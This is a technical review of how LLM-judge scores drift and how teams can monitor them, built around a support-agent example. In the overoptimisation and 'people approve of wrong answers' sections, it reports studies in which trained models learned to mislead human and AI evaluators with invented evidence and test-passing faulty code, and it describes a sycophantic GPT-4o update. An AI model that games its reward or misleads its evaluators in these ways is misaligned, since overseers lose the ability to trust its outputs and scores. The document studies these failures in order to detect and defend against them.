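Most of this evidence is new and has not yet been replicated. Guo's and Sunkavalli's papers are single-author preprints. Both authors fixed their main tests in advance, but only Guo's plans have independent timestamps. Guo's most informative tests will come after the conference announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, when Guo will test whether Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 separate accepted from rejected papers equally well. The decisions will still be an imperfect standard, because they depend partly on the human reviews that the models have been compared with so far.

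### Edits to the judge's prompt

A team can cause the same kinds of drift by changing only the judge's prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports an extreme case in which ChatGPT's average score for the same eight Gemini outputs went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10 over three successive versions of the prompt. All eight outputs failed a check on their required structure under the first version, and none did under the later two. Eight outputs are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but on a plot of these averages over time, Gemini would have appeared to improve dramatically even though its outputs were the same.

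Rewording a rubric can change a judge's scores even when the meaning stays the same. Zhang and Yang paraphrased the rubric for the collapsed Mistral judge and rescored 48 proposals. The share of proposals given the most common score fell from 90 to 65 per cent, and the spread of scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the older version's 0.94. The same paraphrase barely changed the older version's spread. In Sunkavalli's study, a paraphrased rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity for Portuguese essays (a tau of 0.89) but not for English ones (0.56).

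Changing the structure of the rubric can also shift scores. Sunkavalli replaced the five separate scores for each Portuguese essay with a single overall score. Depending on the judge, this made the results up to 0.79 standard deviations harsher or up to 0.41 more lenient. A team that simplifies its rubric could therefore change how its judges rank by severity, and would need to recheck any calibration.

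Two versions of a model may also respond differently to the same prompt edit. Guo's original prompt told the models that most submissions are not accepted. When Guo changed this to say that about 30 per cent are accepted and asked the models to rate accordingly, Opus 5.5 stayed at an accept share of 12 per cent, but Opus 4.6 rose to 92 per cent. The edit should have brought both versions towards 30 per cent, but it widened the gap between them to 79 points. Changing the system prompt in the software that ran the models lowered Opus 4.6 to 57 per cent and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The gap stayed between 43 and 79 points across all the prompts, so the upgrade mattered more than any of these edits.

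### Changes under an unchanged name

The upgrades above were all visible because researchers compared two named versions in each case. But the provider of a hosted judge may change the model, the software that serves it or the rules that route requests without changing the name.

There is little direct evidence of how scores move when a judge is replaced or updated. The best comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which had chatbots score a fixed list of political actions and reforms twice a day. The daily averages drifted gradually, which may reflect changes in public knowledge and opinion. They also jumped abruptly at times, and the paper confirms three of these jumps statistically. An unannounced model update would produce such a jump, but outsiders can't see what the provider changed. A consumer chatbot that scores political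 decisions may also be less stable than a dated model version that grades support replies.

Sunkavalli checked for silent changes in the judges by having each one score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. The checks revealed that the provider had withdrawn access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so that judge never scored the English essays. They found no silent change in the judges that remained available, but with so few essays and checks, they could have missed a small or brief change.

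Other work shows that silent updates can be detected in principle, but it doesn't show how common they are. Guo cites a method that detects them from the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a silent update by giving the same judge a stricter scoring prompt, which is useful for testing an alarm but doesn't show what providers do.

This uncertainty also affects comparisons of named versions. Sunkavalli ran all the judges on one hosting platform, where the provider can point a model's name to a different model, so each measured shift combines the effect of new weights with any change in how the platform served them. Zhang and Yang avoided this with their three open-weight pairs by keeping their own copies of the weights. Even there, Mistral's scores depended on the rubric's wording, so a team that wants a fixed judge has to store the prompt and settings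 along with the weights.

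## When the systems being judged change or are optimised for the score

A team that stores its judge's weights, prompt and settings can prevent judge drift, but its scores may still become less accurate because the agent keeps changing. An agent built on a new model may write replies unlike any the judge learned from. If the team selects or trains the agent on the score, the replies will change in whatever way raises the score.

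### Judging newer systems with an older judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of their 2025 preprint) tested how well fine-tuned judges assess newer systems. Singh and colleagues divided open-weight models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. They trained judges on pairs of solutions from one group, then tested them on pairs from both groups, using problems not used in training. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better model's style. A judge had to choose the correct solution whichever one it was shown first, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

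They tried three training methods. The table shows the one that usually gave the best results, with the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Judge | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
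| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

Judges trained on older solutions did 3 to 6 points worse on newer ones. The untrained versions of these models also scored about 3 to 5 points lower on the newer solutions, so some of that drop is unrelated to the judge's age. The two middle columns give a cleaner comparison because both judges are scored on the same newer solutions. Training on newer solutions raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Across all three methods, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and it ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 on a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

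The drop was smaller when judges trained on newer solutions evaluated older ones. They performed between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older solutions. A team that retrains its judge can therefore usually still use it to score an old baseline.

New questions sometimes reduced a judge's accuracy more than new systems did. The Mistral judge trained on newer solutions was right on 81 per cent of pairs when the solutions were new but the problems came from its training set, and on 71 per cent when the problems were also new. The untrained model scored 38 per cent on both sets, so the new problems were no harder. If the support team fine-tuned a judge on last year's tickets and tested it on new replies to those same tickets, the team could easily overestimate the judge's accuracy on this year's tickets.

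Singh and colleagues also tested an update that takes less compute, giving the older judges one more round of training on newer solutions. They conclude that this largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their raw scores do not seem to support that. On newer solutions, retraining from scratch improved Llama's score by 7.0 points, Mistral Small's by 4.4 and Ministral's by 4.3. The extra round of training improved Llama's score by 3.3 points and Mistral Small's by 0.7, and did not improve Ministral's. A longer update might have done better.

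### How selection finds a score's errors

The models in that study had no connection with the judges. Matters get worse when the score helps decide what the customer sees.

Suppose the support agent drafts 16 replies to each ticket and a preference model picks the one to send (best-of-n selection with n = 16). Each reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winning reply will score about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 points above average. The rest is error, because picking the highest score favours replies that the model overrates. So even if the preference model's errors average zero over all replies, it overrates the ones that customers receive.

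Reinforcement learning applies this pressure repeatedly. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model. Best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as before, so it rarely produces answers the original model would almost never write. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so if the preference model overrates apologies, training can keep adding them until the replies are mostly apologies.

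### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true outcome changes as a language model is optimised for a preference model's score. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so a preference model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small preference model and recorded the large model's score for the answers, which they call the gold score.

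They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the optimised model has moved from the original:

KL = average of log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The average is over answers from the optimised model. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of KL, and the original model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score followed these curves:

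Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the preference model and the method.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for simple arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4, which corresponds to about 147 candidate answers.

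| Candidates (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, 16 candidates give 90 per cent of the possible benefit, and 60,000 are hardly better than four. The small preference model's score keeps rising throughout, so a team watching only that score would see no reason to stop. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

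Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the support example, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's score, but wouldn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the preference model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Larger preference models had a smaller b, which fits this explanation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the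 preference models were barely better than chance.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from the original. In this experiment, the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

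Gao and colleagues also give results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 candidate answers, a small preference model scored "A sponge" highest. Given 100, it scored highest an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much lower gold score than the sponge. Given 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's. The last result looks like a mistake by the gold model. The "true" outcome in these curves is only another preference model's score, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

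### What later work has confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold outcome. Both the reinforcement-learning curve and a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted the results well, so the rise and fall in the gold outcome is better established than either formula.

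Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a larger set of comparisons can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40 per cent.

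The fit was good, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, even when noise had changed about a third of the labels. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but in several settings log M fitted about as well as √(log M). The paper's theory also implies that the KL limit should grow only with log M, because optimising beyond that adds risk without further gain. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but ran no actual reinforcement learning and used no human labels.

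Even a little optimisation can do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy example with five possible outputs. When the score overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. If the score instead overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start, so a team would do harm even if it kept the model close to the original.

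Recent surveys differ on how general the problem is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as a structural instability of training on a proxy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that outcomes may improve, stay the same or worsen as scores rise, and that developers should measure which happens. The second view fits the evidence better because the point where outcomes peak depends on the preference model, the data and the method, and a short training run may never reach it.

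The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and retrain the preference model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run into k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score, if a and b stayed the same in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small models and a simulated labeller. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer, because a model that had overoptimised early often failed to recover.

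The designs Wolf and colleagues tested included ensembles, which average the scores of several preference models or take the lowest. An ensemble helps when one model overrates an answer but the others don't. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, because their members make similar mistakes, as panels of LLM judges do.

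### Whether better preference models solve the problem

Larger or newer preference models may make fewer mistakes than these did. Larger preference models gave higher peaks in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who also found weak evidence that models with equal error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust.

But a fixed test set measures a preference model's accuracy on ordinary replies, while the result of optimisation depends on its accuracy on the few replies it scores highest. Two invented preference models show how much these accuracies can differ. Model A scores replies perfectly, except for the one in 1,000 that contains a certain phrase. It always gives these replies the top score, although they are useless (3 standard deviations below average quality). Model B has no such flaw, but its random errors are as large as the real differences in quality. The last two columns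 show the average true quality of the chosen reply, in standard deviations from the average reply.

| Preference model | Accuracy on random pairs | Best of 4 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare blind spot | 99.8% | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| B: random error | 75% | +0.7 | +2.3 |

With four candidates, A's greater accuracy helps. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains the phrase, and A will choose it. On average, the team would then do better by sending a random reply. The blind spot is also hard to find in advance, since someone who read 500 random replies would have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the phrase.

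Real training runs can show a similar gap between test accuracy and usefulness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Fine-tuning made the two kinds much more similar in how closely they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set.

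The difference reappeared when Liu and colleagues used the judges to train language models. Models trained with the immediate-scoring judges got higher and higher scores from those judges while their gold scores began to fall, as in the earlier curves. This happened even with a judge of 14 billion parameters, whereas training with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters produced a model with very high gold scores.

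The language model had learned to write answers that misled the gold judge instead of helping the user, even though the judging prompt contained a rule meant to prevent this. Reading the answers revealed the problem, but the gold scores alone made it look as if the reasoning judge had solved it. The same answers also misled GPT-4.1, which chose them over Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90 per cent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

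Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges needed access to the gold judge's written reasoning during their own training, so they may also have learned its blind spots. The gold score usually falls, but here it did not because the gold judge failed too.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Even a preference model that predicted human approval perfectly would be a poor training target if people often approved of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both with known correct answers. Human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

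After standard training on human preferences, the language models became better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. If half of all answers are wrong, a 24-point rise adds 12 points to the approval rate with no increase in correct answers. The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests an evaluator would probably try.

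With more time, the evaluators might have caught more of the errors, but paid raters and customers are usually in a hurry too. A transport test that used hurried evaluators' verdicts as oracle labels would miss any error the judge shared with them.

OpenAI had a related problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

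The update included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good before the launch, and small A/B tests suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

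The two cases failed at different rungs of the ladder of targets:

| Rung | Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | Rose during training | Offline evaluations looked good |
| Approval by ordinary people | Rose | User ratings were part of the reward |
| Expert verdict or known answer | No improvement in correctness | Some expert testers had doubts |
| Observed behaviour | Not measured | Small A/B tests looked favourable |
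| Long-run benefit | Not measured | OpenAI withdrew the update |

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the score predicted approval well enough, but approval was a bad surrogate for correctness, so a more accurate preference model would not have helped. In OpenAI's case, the favourable A/B tests were the more serious failure, because live experiments are the usual check on an offline score. The random audits that Schultzberg recommends would not have helped either if the outcome they measured was whether users liked the answers.

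The testers' impressions were a better guide than the A/B tests, which is another reason to doubt that behavioural measures should always rank above expert judgement. But this is only one case, and testers probably have vague doubts about many harmless updates too. OpenAI's account also doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes.

### When evaluators change their criteria

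Teams often learn what to check for only after an output has gone wrong. Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* using EvalGen, a tool that suggests evaluation criteria, collects the user's grades for some outputs, and selects the automated checks that best match those grades.

In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine industry practitioners tried a tool for evaluating LLM outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria and reinterpret existing ones, a process called criteria drift. Some criteria depended on which outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written a complete rubric at the start. The study was too small to show how common criteria drift is, and it did not measure how much the drift changes a typical score.

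Suppose the support staff grade 200 replies for a calibration and decide halfway through that a correct refund reply must state the deadline for the claim. If 10 per cent of all replies are correct except for a missing deadline, the first 100 labels overstate quality by 10 percentage points under the new standard, and the average over all 200 overstates it by 5. The staff can fix this by grading the first 100 replies again under the new standard.

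Going back to the old rubric would also make the labels consistent, but the staff would have to ignore something they now think customers need. Optimisation probably makes such revisions more frequent, because it produces replies that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. If the team adds the deadline rule to the judge's prompt and trains on the new score, the agent may start inventing deadlines, and the staff will need another criterion.

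## Detecting drift and telling a changed judge from a changed system

When the support agent's pass rate falls from 70 per cent in June to 62 per cent in July, the team should first rule out chance. With 100 judged replies a month, an 8-point fall is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be noise. With 1,000 a month, the same fall is almost four standard errors, so something has probably changed, whether the judge, its prompt, the agent or the questions customers ask. The replies may also be as good as before but written in a style that the judge marks down.

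### What an anchor set can isolate

An anchor set is a fixed collection of old outputs and their human labels. Suppose in June the team set aside 300 replies and recorded both the staff's verdicts and the judge's. In July, the current judge scores the same 300 replies. Changes in the agent or the customers can't affect the result, because the replies are the same. If the pass rate on them has also fallen by about 8 points, the judge has changed. If the pass rate hasn't changed, the team has to look for another cause.

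The team doesn't need human labels to detect this change. The labels are the same in both months, so they cancel when the team subtracts the judge's average error in June from its average error in July. The team needs the labels afterwards, to tell whether the new verdicts are better or worse than the old ones.

Anchors can't show that customers have become less patient, because no customer responds to them. They also can't show that a judge fails on a kind of reply the agent has only recently started writing. A change that affects one topic is easy to miss too. If the judge becomes stricter on refund replies and their pass rate falls by 20 points, the overall pass rate falls by only 2 points when these replies make up a tenth of the anchors.

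Outdated labels can hide a judge's errors or falsely suggest drift. After a refund policy changes, a judge that still applies the old policy will keep agreeing with the old labels, so the anchors won't reveal its errors. If the team then corrects the judge's prompt, its verdicts will move away from the labels and look like drift, even though they are now right.

### Two monitors and a guard window

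*Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, combines an anchor set with a monitor of new outputs and uses the timing of their alarms to tell whether the judge or the system changed.

The main monitor tracks the quality of the system's outputs. A cheap judge scores every new output, an expensive judge scores a random 30 per cent, and the monitor combines their scores much as prediction-powered inference does. It runs a separate test for each combination of topic and quality rating, such as the helpfulness of creative-writing answers. A single test per rating, pooled over all topics, never detected a mild fall confined to one topic. Each test checks for evidence that the average score has dropped more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the monitor treats the expensive judge's scores as correct, so it can raise the same alarm when that judge becomes stricter as when the system gets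 worse.

The anchor monitor tracks changes in the judge. After every fifth new output, the current judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, and the monitor compares the new score with the anchor's human label.

Evidence builds up in both monitors through imaginary bets. In a simplified version, the judge originally passed 60 per cent of the anchors, and a gambler with $1 bets that it has become stricter. Each re-scored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

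1 + λ × (0.6 − verdict)

where the verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a pass multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and a fail by 1.3. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1, so the game is fair. If the judge now passes only 40 per cent, the average multiplier is 1.1, and the wealth typically reaches $100 after about 70 anchors. A fall from 60 to 52 per cent would take about 350 anchors even with the best choice of λ.

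In a fair game, the gambler's average wealth stays at $1 under any rule for when to stop. If the gambler stops on reaching $100, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 100, because a higher chance would push the average above $1. This limit holds however often the team looks at the result. Li runs ten of these bets on the anchors, one in each direction for each of five quality ratings, so raising an alarm when any bet reaches $100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10 per cent.

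The verdict on the cause is then "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within a guard window of W outputs after it. If the window ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system". For example, if W is 300 and the main alarm comes at output 900, an anchor alarm at output 1,100 makes the verdict "judge", but one at output 1,300 is too late because the window ended at output 1,200, and the verdict is "system".

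Re-scoring the anchors therefore has to reveal a change in the judge quickly enough. In one test with an artificially stricter judge and a window of 50 outputs, 200 anchors re-scored at every fifth output gave the correct verdict in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors re-scored at every twentieth output, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60. A wider window reduces such mistakes, but the team then waits longer to learn that its system really has become worse.

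### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A single test at the 5 per cent level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. If a team runs the test on a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The chance is higher still if the team tests after every new score and stops at the first significant result, because random variation can cause a false alarm at any of those tests.

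Li tried this with a rolling z-test, which compares the average of the most recent anchor scores with the original average. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 outputs, so the test could run up to about 240 times. It raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3 per cent for the betting method. Li calls the rolling z-test the industry default but cites no survey of what companies do.

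A team that checks on a fixed schedule can more simply use a stricter significance level for each test. Twelve monthly tests at the 0.4 per cent level have a combined false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent a year. The betting method is more useful when scores arrive continuously and someone may act on them at any moment.

### How well the method worked

Li staged all the changes using stored outputs from two datasets. One was HelpSteer2, a public set of assistant answers with human ratings, and the other was a set of summaries. Each change began at output 300. For the two realistic judge changes, Li had the outputs judged again. The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expensive judge, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the second kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter scoring prompt. To imitate a worse system, Li drew the later outputs on one topic from those that the expensive judge had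 scored low and the cheap judge had scored high.

| Change, with 200 anchors | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version, detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, correct verdict (W = 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse system, correct verdict | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The figure of 60 out of 60 slightly overstates detection. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97 per cent for the same change, probably because two of the alarms came before it. The median delay was about 500 outputs, or 100 anchor scores. None of these runs ended with the change being attributed to the system, but that was partly guaranteed, because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor tests only for falls in scores.

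The stricter prompt is the better test of attribution because it pushes the main monitor towards an alarm. Half of the 120 runs also included a staged drop in the system's quality. The method still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A team that took this verdict to mean the system was fine would miss the drop.

All 60 runs of a test draw on the same stored scores, so they show only how reliably the method detects one particular change.

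The false-alarm guarantee needs an exact baseline, which Li gets by averaging stored scores for all 200 anchors. A live judge gives slightly different scores on each run, so its baseline will be slightly wrong, and a monitor that runs long enough may report that error as drift. Averaging several baseline runs would reduce this error.

### Two cheaper checks

Sunkavalli tested a simpler monitor on the Brazilian practice essays. The old and new versions of a judge each score the same 20 essays three times, and a paired t-test compares each essay's two averages, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. The remaining variation reflects how unevenly the upgrade affects different essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points on the 1,000-point scale.

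For four of the five version shifts, 20 essays gave this test at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting the change. The fifth, a 19-point shift between two Opus versions, needed about 100 essays. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5 per cent. Sunkavalli added this analysis after the main study and resampled scores already collected, so the test hasn't yet been tried on a new upgrade.

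A shift in the average doesn't reveal whether the new judge is usable. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on a small anchor set that includes outputs known to be sound and outputs known to be flawed. It asks three questions in order:

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped distinguishing outputs? | Over half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
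| Has the order changed? | Tau between the versions is below the tau between two runs of either version | Re-score everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | Over 10 per cent of anchors cross the pass mark | Recalibrate |

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the audit on two new pairs of hosted models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 12.5 per cent of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the audit recommended recalibration. The share on the larger pool was 33 per cent, so the audit identified the right problem but badly underestimated its size.

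The middle question seems too strict. Tau between versions fell below both same-version values in all three open-weight upgrades and in the GPT pair, so a team following the table literally would have re-scored everything for Qwen and GPT, although Zhang and Yang recommend recalibration for both. The size of the gap is more informative, since it was small for Qwen and much larger for Gemma.

The audit needs few anchors if they include both sound and flawed outputs. For the two upgrades that left the judge working, such samples of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set of 48 at least 94 per cent of the time. When eight anchors were chosen at random, 62 per cent of samples lacked the mix needed to calculate the separation. A larger sample is needed when a result is close to a threshold.

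The paired monitor needs few enough resources to run every month as a check for unannounced changes. The audit makes more sense when the team knows a new judge is coming and has to decide how to respond.

### Pinned versions and their retirement

A team can avoid most planned changes to the judge by pinning it, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. The provider may still change how it serves the pinned version, and pinning works only until the provider retires that version.

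On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before requests to a publicly released model begin to fail. Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Sunkavalli's judges, began to fail on 30 November 2026. Other companies' cloud platforms set their own dates, so the same model may become unavailable there earlier or later.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Dated versions are retired too. GPT-5, which produced Landesberg and Narayan's oracle labels, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o mini, which rated Schultzberg's headlines, on 14 January 2027. After those dates, other researchers can reanalyse the stored scores from these studies but can't easily collect new ones from the same models.

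The tools and settings used to run a judge can also disappear. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation tools and customers' stored prompts. Sunkavalli ran the checks for silent changes at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, but Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its interface. A team using that version has to average several runs instead.

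The team should therefore keep its own copies of the judge's prompt, the anchors and every score the judge has given them.

### Linking old and new scores

If the old and new judges both score the same outputs before the team retires the old one, the team can use those scores to put the two judges on one scale. The simplest method is to add the average difference between them (old minus new) to each of the new judge's scores.

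Suppose half the replies in the overlap are warm but vague and half are curt but correct. Judge A scores both kinds one point lower than the old judge does. Judge B's scores are also one point lower on average, but it scores the warm, vague replies higher than the curt, correct ones.

| | Old judge | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt and correct | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Warm and vague | 5 | 4 | 6 |
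| Average in the overlap | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average when 80% are warm and vague | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| The same average after adding 1 | | 5.4 | 6.6 |

The link adds 1 to both judges' scores. If the agent changes so that 80 per cent of its replies are warm and vague, the old judge's average would fall from 6 to 5.4, and judge A's linked average would fall by the same amount. Judge B's linked average would rise to 6.6, so the team's chart would show an improvement instead of a decline. No conversion that keeps B's ranking could correct this.

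Linking worked well for averages in Sunkavalli's data. Adjusting each of Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 with 100 human-scored essays removed, on average, the false 133-point decline between them. The remaining error was within 13 points in 95 per cent of simulated cases.

Individual scores improved much less. After the same kind of adjustment, the typical error against the human scores, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 160. One of the strictest judges still put 26 per cent of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. A flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse than shifting the average, probably because 100 essays were too few to fit it.

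The overlap also has to cover the range of scores the team needs to convert. The older Gemma judge scored Zhang and Yang's anchors only between 6 and 8, which left the slope of the conversion almost undetermined. Converting scores with a line fitted to 24 of these anchors increased the average gap on other proposals to 0.74 standard deviations, from 0.06 without conversion.

### A schedule for the support agent

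No single check covers every kind of drift, so the support team could combine several:

| When | What the team does | Drift it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Has the judge re-score 300 anchors | A change in the judge, its prompt or its serving |
| Every month | Has staff label 200 random new replies without seeing the judge's verdicts | A judge that misreads the agent's current replies |
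| Every quarter, and after a policy change | Has staff label 50 of the anchors again | A change in the standard |
| At a random share of launches | Keeps some customers on the old version and compares resolution | Score gains that no longer help customers |
| Before replacing the judge | Has both judges score the anchors and recent replies | A change in origin, order or resolution of the scores |

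The anchor check can use a paired test at the 0.4 per cent level. If 10 per cent of the anchors switch from pass to fail and 2 per cent switch the other way, the pass rate falls by 8 points, and with 300 anchors the team has nearly a 90 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Staff should not use the anchors when working on the judge's prompt, because a prompt tuned on them may do better on them than on other replies. When staff re-label the anchors each quarter, they can also add some recent replies, keeping most of the old ones so that the two sets overlap.

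If the July drop sets off the anchor alarm, the team should stop comparing July with June until it has linked the scores or re-scored both months with the same judge. It should also check July's replies against the staff's labels, since the agent may also have become worse.

If the anchors are steady and the staff's labels also show fewer correct replies, the fall is real. With a judge as accurate as the one in the earlier calibration example, 200 labels a month would confirm a true fall of 8 points about four times in five. The team can then run the current agent on June's tickets. If it does as well as it did in June, July's tickets were probably harder, but if it does worse, the agent has changed.

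If staff pass as many replies as before, the judge is marking down something new in the agent's style, and the fresh labels can help recalibrate it. Overrating is more dangerous because people rarely investigate a rising score. An agent trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to write replies that the judge overrates, while the judge's scores on the anchors look normal because the anchors predate the training. Only the fresh labels would reveal this, and only if staff have enough time to catch the errors.

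Staff and judge may also agree that the replies are as good as ever while fewer tickets stay resolved. Between launches, the team can check for this by tracking how often tickets stay resolved when staff marked the reply correct. A fall in that rate points to something outside the reply, such as a slower refund process or less patient customers. The randomised launches test only whether changes that raise the score still raise resolution, and their results take longest to accumulate.

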